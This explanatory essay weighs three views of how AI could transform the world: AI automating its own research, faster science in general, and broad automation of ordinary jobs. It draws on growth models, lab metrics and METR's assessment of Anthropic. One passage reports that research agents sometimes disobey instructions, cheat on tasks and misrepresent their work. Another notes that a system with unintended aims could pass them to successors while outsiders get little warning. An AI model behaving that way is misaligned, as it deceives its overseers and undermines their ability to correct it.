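An effect that passes through several steps is as strong as the product of the elasticities along the way. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and each extra per cent of capabilities adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, then the two steps together add 0.6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, or *R*. Acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress speeds up even with a fixed number of people and computers, when

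*r* × *s* × *q* > 1.

Writing ε(Y,X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, and Ȧ for the speed at which *A* rises, the three terms are:

- *r*, the return to research, or ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)). Over a period of steady progress, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- *s*, the response of research effort to capabilities, or ε(R,C).
- *q*, the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, or ε(C,A).

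### Why full automation may not be enough

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would certainly follow once machines could design better machines, but whether it does depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that agents do all the research, and that each doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many of them. If the next doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it will take 50 per cent longer despite the larger workforce, and progress will slow down. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will speed up. In this fully automated case *s* × *q* equals one, so progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than one.

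Full automation isn't necessary either. Progress could sustain its own acceleration even if people still did some of the research, as long as better models contributed enough to it.

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed near these levels after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

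This calculation is very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent interval for *r* extends below one, where progress would fade instead. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and point out that most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would raise it. The 17-month figure also holds only if nothing else slows progress, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. It illustrates how the mechanism could work, but is a poor basis for a forecast.

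Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step a hundred times cheaper would roughly halve the total cost, and further work on it would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI should help most where checking results takes few resources. Agents can quickly test whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing a new model design takes far more resources. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

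### The 15 per cent threshold and the 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate two of the three terms. They set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *q* at 6.5 by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used to train them. The third term, *s*, must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Under their conversion of the index into a measure of capabilities, this means one extra point must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

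Tripling algorithmic efficiency in a year adds about seven points to the index. To triple efficiency again the next year without new staff or computers, a laboratory needs those seven points to triple its research effort. If each point raises effort by 15 per cent, seven points multiply it by about 2.7, which is nearly enough. If each point raises effort by 9 per cent, seven points multiply it by only 1.8, and new staff and computers have to supply the rest.

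The paper's rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent. The estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time researchers had no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In a survey that Anthropic reported in April 2026 alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that their gain from using Claude was about fourfold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and 16 increases of 9 per cent compound to roughly a factor of four.

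The estimate therefore depends on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider very likely too high. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4 per cent per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers every stage of training, is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain.

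An average also hides any trend. A fourfold improvement over 16 points could consist of gains of 3 per cent per point over the first eight and 15 per cent over the last eight. In that case the loop would already be about strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

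A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 per cent per point, *r* × *s* × *q* is a little under 0.6. If it stayed at 0.6, and staff and computing power kept growing as before, the model implies that algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). A laboratory could double its pace with AI's help and still depend on hiring people and buying chips to sustain that pace.

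### The laboratories' own measures

Some companies use "self-improvement" for any contribution that AI makes to better models, and others only for a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that the weaker kind has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and says that AI has not yet reached that point.

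The most widely quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figures show how much the work has changed, but they are a poor guide to the speed of research. An agent may write thirty lines where a person would have written ten. Even if an agent writes a program in an hour, a team that has to wait two weeks for an experiment won't finish much sooner.

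Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring what the loop requires. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so their errors could distort the index. Leading a task also doesn't include deciding whether the task is worth doing. If the 26 per cent were mostly routine work, it would account for much less than 26 per cent of the progress.

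OpenAI uses a milestone instead. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set research priorities. In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, since the company could have used that computing for something else. However, the share may have started near zero.

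In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on real research tasks. If he is right, agents' ability to do the work that matters most has not improved in step with the company's much heavier use of them.

The agents' record on whole projects is mixed. Business Standard describes a trial in which Anthropic gave agents an unsolved safety problem, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it in 800 cumulative hours. That is roughly ten times the hours the people worked, but a company can buy millions of agent hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison on choosing what to do next, which many people regard as a matter of taste. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the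 time, up from 50 per cent for earlier Claude models. Chan and colleagues add that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the conference.

Agents still have serious weaknesses as researchers. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

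### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

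METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. On those figures, AI increased the pace by roughly 70 per cent of its old level, and everything else increased it by about 20 per cent. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom contributes fully autonomously.

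METR's estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it counts models that Anthropic has not yet released.

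The assessment also casts doubt on staff surveys. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured pace had only doubled. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. The fourfold gain behind the 9 per cent estimate has the same weakness.

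Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it has changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. A loop well below the threshold could also double the pace of progress. METR's findings make the view that AI research comes first considerably more plausible than it was a year ago, but they don't show that progress can yet sustain its own acceleration.

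### How the change would reach the world

An AI company that had automated its research could use the same agents to work on other problems. Chan and colleagues expect it to deploy highly capable systems to develop new technologies, perhaps bringing medical cures forward by years or decades. The company could start this work without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganise, but it would still need laboratories and factories to test and make what its agents designed.

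The first effects would probably be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider rapid progress more likely in software, mathematics and other work that can be readily checked than in messier fields. A narrow lead could still matter a great deal. A state with much better cyber capabilities than its rivals might turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might threaten to act first.

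The speed of change would itself cause problems, because workers, courts and regulators can adapt to a change spread over twenty years much more easily than to the same change in two. Defences may also lag behind threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Researchers who left more of their work to AI would have fewer chances to notice mistakes, and might lose the expertise to recognise them. A system with aims its makers did not intend could then pass those aims on to its successors.

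Outsiders might get little warning of this. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover such use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Faster research would also not show up clearly in national statistics, because it would happen in a few laboratories with only thousands of employees. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* adds that automation is unlikely to happen as a single recognisable event.

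Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so even METR's readers have to take much of its assessment on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply.

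A company's public account can also lag behind its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

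## The view that the gains come through science at large

AI could transform the world through research even if it never designs its own successors. If models made research into new drugs, batteries, crops and building materials several times as fast, the results would reach people who never use a chatbot. People who hold this view treat AI research done by AI as one field among hundreds, and care more about how fast the others can progress.

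### Karnofsky's and Amodei's arguments

*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a kind of AI that could meet the definition of transformative AI Karnofsky had given five years earlier. He calls it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could be one system or several that together do essentially all the human work that goes into speeding up science and technology. A PASTA might be very bad at comforting a child or running a restaurant. But the supply of researchers, which now depends on how many people are born and how long they study, would depend on how many computers people could build, and some of the research would go into building better computers.

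In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumed that AI would be highly intelligent and asked what would still slow research down. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He suggested studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Jones (2025) quotes this suggestion in an economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Amodei expected research to be slowed by the time cells and animals take to grow, a possible lack of the right data, systems too chaotic to predict, and people's laws and habits. Even so, he predicted that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

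Amodei's prediction would mean progress at roughly ten times the present speed. He argued mainly that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Small groups of very able people made these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so more ability should produce more of them. Amodei's company sells models to scientists, which is a reason to treat his estimate with some care.

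PASTA can by definition do every part of research that humans do, so Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on when such a system will exist. Amodei's argument depends on how much research time is spent waiting rather than thinking.

### Why new ideas matter more than extra work

Real income per person in the United States is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, and Americans live about 35 years longer. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) attributes this mainly to new ways of doing things. In the mid-nineteenth century, a family going from Illinois to California spent five or six months in a covered wagon. The trip now takes less than five hours by plane, an improvement that more wagons could not have produced.

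A new idea can help everyone at once for as long as it stays useful, whereas an hour of ordinary work mostly helps whoever pays for it. Suppose a country gains AI workers equal to 1 per cent of its workforce. If they do ordinary jobs, and the country adds machines and buildings to match, output rises by about 1 per cent and stays there. If they instead do research, and every year find improvements that raise everyone's output by half a per cent, they add less than the ordinary workers would in the first year. But the old improvements remain in use while new ones arrive, so the gain reaches 5 per cent after ten years and 22 per cent after forty. A country twice the size would gain twice as much in total from the same discoveries.

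The weak point in this example is the steady half per cent, since ideas tend to get harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts this, but argues that automated research could more than make up for it, because it may be fairly easy to multiply the number of cheap artificial researchers by 20. That works only in fields where a shortage of researchers limits progress. Some economists also doubt that research contributes as much to growth as this account implies.

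Even a modest speed-up could matter. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, people would be about 50 times as well off after 150 years, rather than about 15 times. So science could greatly change life over that period even if growth stayed far below the 30 per cent a year that Davidson considered.

Another argument for expecting AI to help science in particular is that each researcher masters a smaller part of knowledge as it accumulates, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. He cites a study by Hill and colleagues in which papers and patents did worse the further researchers and inventors moved from their earlier work, a penalty that has grown since the 1970s. A model trained on the literature of every field might suggest combinations that no specialist would think of. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for finding new materials, proposed about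 ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known of before.

So far, people using AI don't seem to be taking on a wider range of work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) compared who did what on about 120,000 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, fewer team members took part in each activity, and each person did a narrower range of activities. The study measured the division of labour rather than the range of people's ideas, so the models could still be widening those ideas.

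### Estimates for different fields

The best-known estimates of how much AI could speed up research come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Jones. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, computer science and statistics could produce up to 15 times as much research, according to EconoTimes, and chemistry and biology three or four times as much. Wide use of models' existing abilities could double output in some fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the highest figure as 16 times.

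The study used 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that 129,000 were with Claude's chat and Cowork products and 78,000 were with its coding agent. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists who actively used AI, mostly in the life and health sciences. The survey therefore leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, and it provides relatively little evidence about computer science, where the estimated gains are largest.

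Suppose every project needs the same mix of tasks, and AI cuts the time for some of them to zero. If those tasks used to take a share *s* of researchers' time, the same researchers can now complete 1/(1−*s*) times as many projects. Doubling output requires *s* to be 50 per cent, a fourfold rise requires 75 per cent, and a 15-fold rise 93 per cent.

The formula gives a tenfold gain if AI could take over 90 per cent of a field's work and a twentyfold gain at 95 per cent, so a small error in the share estimated for computer science would change its 15-fold figure a great deal. The figures for biology and chemistry are less sensitive to such errors.

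IT之家 also reports how researchers divide their time. Data analysis takes 27.6 per cent of it, writing and communication 16 per cent, and collecting data 28.6 per cent. If analysis and writing took no time, output would rise about 1.8-fold. If everything except collecting data took no time, it would rise 3.5-fold, which is within the range for biology and chemistry. This is only a rough check, because researchers collect some data at a keyboard. People already use Claude mostly for analysis and writing, which made up about two-thirds of the sessions, while data collection made up only 11.5 per cent.

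Present gains look smaller than a doubling. For *AI in Science*, a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would allow about 20 per cent more research. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 46 per cent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if AI speeds up having ideas more than testing them. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

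These are people's own estimates, and METR's work at Anthropic showed how far such estimates can exceed measured progress. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study covered scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use.

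### Research as a set of tasks

The simple arithmetic assumes that a laboratory can't make up for less of an expensive task by doing more of a free one. Often it can, at least partly. A chemist with unlimited simulations can test a million compounds on a computer and make only the best ten. Jones builds this into a model in which a laboratory with a fixed budget spreads its money over many tasks, some for people and some for machines. The speed of progress is

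Ż = ζ*Z*^φ × [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

*Z* is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and Ż is how fast it improves. The output of task *j* is *r*(*j*), and ζ is a constant. The part in brackets is a kind of average over all the tasks, and the lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks pull it down. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one output then grows without limit, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

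In this model the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/(1−θ). If AI makes free the tasks that used to take up a share *s* of the budget, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1−*s*)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ is zero, this is the fixed-proportions formula with money in place of time. When θ is −1, σ is one half, and the gain is the square of the fixed-proportions gain. Making three-quarters of the budget free then speeds progress up 16 times instead of four, and a 15-fold gain requires making 74 per cent of the budget free instead of 93 per cent.

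Jones's model therefore gives larger gains than a fixed-proportions model when AI takes over the same share of the work, but the gains are still modest when AI is brilliant at only a few things. Jones assumes that machines of all kinds account for about a third of research spending. If they all became infinitely productive at their present tasks, with θ at −1, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If only half of that spending went on tasks suited to AI, and the rest on microscopes, buildings and the like, the factor would be 1.44.

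In Jones's illustration, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of the research tasks that people do now, however capable the AI is. If it took over 60 per cent of them, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it took over 80 per cent, about ten times. Amodei's geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up in any field where more than half of the human work has to happen outside a computer.

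All this depends on θ. Jones cites a study he wrote with Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and typically about −1. But the study looked at differences between people, and AI might combine with other inputs differently. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they used to.

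The formulas give only the immediate speed-up. If progress makes further advances harder, as Jones thinks the evidence suggests for productivity as a whole, some of the gain fades. Even if a few fields gain a lot, slower ones could also limit overall growth.

### What AI has done in mathematics and biology

AI could do almost everything in mathematics, because the whole cycle of proposing and checking results can happen inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first for this reason, and that other fields will follow as they find faster ways to validate results. The paper describes quick progress in mathematics, from medal-level results on problems from the Olympiad, a competition for school students, to steady new proofs of open research problems.

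Some of the checking can be automatic. If a proof is written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, whereas a proof in ordinary prose may contain errors that its readers miss. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result is new or interesting.

This last kind of work may grow quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes many results that agents produced in theoretical fields. Its authors think agents can already do much of the ordinary research in areas like theirs, but they had not checked enough of the results to know how many were correct or new.

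The physicist Matthew Schwartz had a similar experience when he used Claude to produce 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. One set of calculations solved 30 complex integrals from particle physics, half of which nobody had calculated before. But many results were correct and unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz also noticed that he could judge Claude's claims in his own field but tended to agree with it in others, which weakens the case that AI will let researchers move freely between fields.

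In biology, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, an early step in making many drugs, and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its individual designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. The same step has taken specialists weeks or months per target. This is an impressive gain in one step, but a protein that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine.

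It can also be hard to say how much AI contributed to a discovery. Suppose a laboratory studies an enzyme for several years and shares its findings with a model, which then works out what the enzyme does. The company that built the model could truthfully say that the model helped make the discovery, but the case would be poor evidence of how quickly AI could have made it without those years of human work.

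### From a molecule to a medicine

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) discusses what would still hold science back if AI beat people at nearly every scientific task on a computer. These limits include physical evidence, validation and trust. Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, illustrates them in practice. According to R&D World (2026), Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of the drug company Novo Nordisk was one of the scientists who spent more than three decades turning the underlying biology into these products.

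Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. The body destroys the natural hormone within minutes, so chemists had to design a version that lasts for days. AI could probably have shortened this design work a lot. It might also have led someone to take the hormone's effect on appetite seriously sooner, which could have saved years.

Semaglutide then went through clinical trials, and American regulators approved it for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021. In STEP 1, a central obesity trial, 1,961 adults took the drug or a placebo for 68 weeks. The SELECT trial followed more than 17,000 people for over three years on average to test whether the drug also prevents heart attacks and strokes. Better software could have recruited these patients and analysed the results faster, but it could not have shortened the 68 weeks of treatment in STEP 1.

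Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. As an example, he pointed to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in well under a year.

This argument is good when applied to benefits but weaker when applied to harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, doctors need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A drug that healthy people would take for decades, such as one to prevent dementia, would need long trials even if it worked extremely well.

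AI could still increase the number of new medicines without making any single trial faster. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design raised the success rate from, say, one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many medicines. But if trials and approval take eight years, drugs discovered in 2030 would not reach patients until about 2038.

Some physical work could also speed up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes laboratories that offer experiments as a programmable service, so software can order a test and receive the results. This would speed up experiments on cells and chemicals much more than studies of patients.

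### Cheaper papers and better science

The objection most specific to science is that AI may speed up the writing of papers without speeding up discovery, and may even slow discovery down. Universities hire and promote people partly by counting their papers. Suppose a young biologist can spend three years on a risky experiment or write six safe papers. If AI lets her write thirty safe papers in that time but does little for the experiment, choosing the experiment now means giving up thirty papers instead of six. If enough researchers choose the safe papers, discovery slows even as the number of papers grows. Reviewers also have more papers to read and less time to spot the important ones.

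Some evidence supports this worry. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, in which output per researcher rose by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on the field and the author's background. It also cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that publications have multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. They expect AI to widen this gap, because it speeds up production without removing what holds back progress.

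Mint's *AI in research may boost individual success, but limit scientific exploration* reports on a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6 per cent and reduced scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22 per cent. The researchers think AI draws people towards fields that already have plenty of data.

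In an Anthropic survey of social scientists, 70 per cent were more optimistic about AI's effect on their own productivity than about its effect on the social sciences, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. The researchers suspect that respondents worry about overloaded reviewers and more selective reporting.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ambitious scientists may take up new tools first, in which case AI doesn't explain most of the threefold difference in papers. And a narrower range of topics isn't bad if the remaining topics are the ones where progress is possible.

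Universities could also change what they reward. Once anyone can produce a competent paper in a week, a hiring committee learns very little from a long list of papers and has a reason to look at something else. AI can also do some of the checking. An AI data editor that Schwartz describes examined the replication files of 4,452 economics papers, a job that few people would volunteer for. But academic habits change slowly, and a university that stops counting papers while its rivals and funders still count them may hurt its own staff.

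The objection applies mainly to academic research. A drug company earns nothing from a paper about a drug that doesn't work, and a battery maker soon finds out whether its cells hold a charge. Companies have other bad incentives, such as to neglect diseases of the poor, but they have no incentive to flood journals. However, they rely on basic research from universities, so a decline there could eventually leave them with fewer good ideas to develop.

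## The view that broad automation of ordinary work matters most

Most people work in jobs such as driving, nursing, selling, cooking, bookkeeping or customer service, and employers spend far more on this work than on research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in April 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will therefore change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs on a huge scale. They expected this to hold even after AI could do all of a researcher's work.

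Erdil and Barnett disagreed with the heads of the leading AI companies. They counted three of the five benefits that Amodei discusses in *Machines of Loving Grace* as coming from research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on science may "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett had a commercial interest of their own, since by the following month they were writing for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary jobs.

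Proponents of this view deny that research would be the most valuable use of language models, though they accept that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

### How much growth comes from research

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and growth accounting divides its growth among several causes. One is capital deepening, as when a builder gets a digger instead of a shovel, and another is total factor productivity.

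American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Capital deepening accounted for around half of this, and growth in total factor productivity for about 0.8 percentage points. By official estimates, research financed by private firms contributed 0.2 of those points. Erdil and Barnett take their figure for public research from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who attributed a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research explain about 0.4 points, a fifth of labour productivity growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest of total factor productivity growth.

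Newer data have changed this picture only slightly. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate of the share of public research from a quarter to a fifth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour productivity grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, with capital contributing 0.9 percentage points and total factor productivity 0.8.

However, the official figure for private research covers only part of its effect. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts what spills over to other firms but leaves out the direct return to whoever paid for the research. If a drug company develops a new medicine, the figure includes what its rivals learn but not its own profits. The agency advises readers to count both the spillovers and the direct return.

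The direct return appears to be counted elsewhere in the accounts, because statisticians treat research as an asset of the company that owns it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) attributes 0.3 points of labour productivity growth to research in both 2023 and 2024, and the average for 2020 to 2024 is about a quarter of a point. Adding this to the 0.4 points is crude, because the periods differ, but it would raise research's share from a fifth to about a third.

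American accounts also leave out benefits that go abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that public nondefence research in the United States returns about twice as much to the world as to Americans. Some American growth must likewise come from research done in other countries.

Erdil and Barnett find the objection about undercounted spillovers plausible, but doubt that research could explain most of total factor productivity growth, because productivity varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. On these figures, research is probably much more important than they suggest, but not the main source of growth.

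### Doubling labour and doubling research

In the United States, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.6. Erdil and Barnett think this is about five times the elasticity for research, which would be about 0.12. Doubling an input multiplies output by two to the power of its elasticity, so doubling effective labour, whether it comes from people or AI, would raise output by about 52 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for doubling research.

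Some economists, including Bloom and colleagues in a well-known study, assume that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported, but calculate that the study implies a research elasticity of about 0.3. At that elasticity, doubling research would raise output by about 23 per cent, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

This comparison ignores how long discoveries take to reach products and how long they stay useful afterwards. It also holds capital fixed. If the country instead adds buildings and machines in proportion to output, doubling labour eventually doubles output, while doubling research raises it by about 15 per cent, or 41 per cent at the higher elasticity.

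More seriously, the comparison leaves out how many workers each doubling takes. Erdil and Barnett say that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If pay were equal, doubling labour in general would take about 20 times as many AI workers as doubling research labour.

If the first AI workers equalled 1 per cent of the workforce, they would raise output by about 0.6 per cent in ordinary jobs. In research, they would increase the number of researchers by about a fifth, which would raise output by about 2 per cent, or between 5 and 6 per cent at the higher elasticity. So even on Erdil and Barnett's own figures, the first AI workers would raise output more in research, as long as laboratories had enough equipment for them.

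That advantage shrinks as researchers become more plentiful. Output is highest when about a sixth of all workers do research at the lower elasticity, or a third at the higher one, compared with about one in twenty now. In either case, a country with ten AI workers for every person would put most of them in jobs outside research. The calculation therefore supports Erdil and Barnett's conclusion when AI labour is abundant, but not while capable AI is scarce.

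Companies might not use their first AI workers for research. A firm that uses an AI bookkeeper keeps the savings, whereas much of the benefit of its research goes to competitors and customers. Partly for this reason, Erdil and Barnett expect most AI systems to earn their revenue outside research.

The same gap between private and social benefit weakens one of their checks. They compare their estimate that capital deepening contributes five times as much to productivity growth as research does with US spending, which is about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. The ratios match, but spending is a good guide to value only if investors keep most of the value they create. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that the government's nondefence research has returned 140 to 210 per cent, and conclude that the country spends far too little on it.

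### Which jobs AI could take over first

Much of a medical scientist's work requires more than abstract reasoning, according to an analysis by Erdil and Barnett. They took 14 tasks from O*NET, an American survey of occupations, and judged that AI could do only six of them through abstract reasoning alone, including writing articles and applying for grants. Those six include only one of the five tasks that O*NET ranks as most important. Medical scientists also have to handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and direct studies. These results weaken a common reason for expecting AI to automate science early, which is that science is mostly reasoning and language models increasingly reason well.

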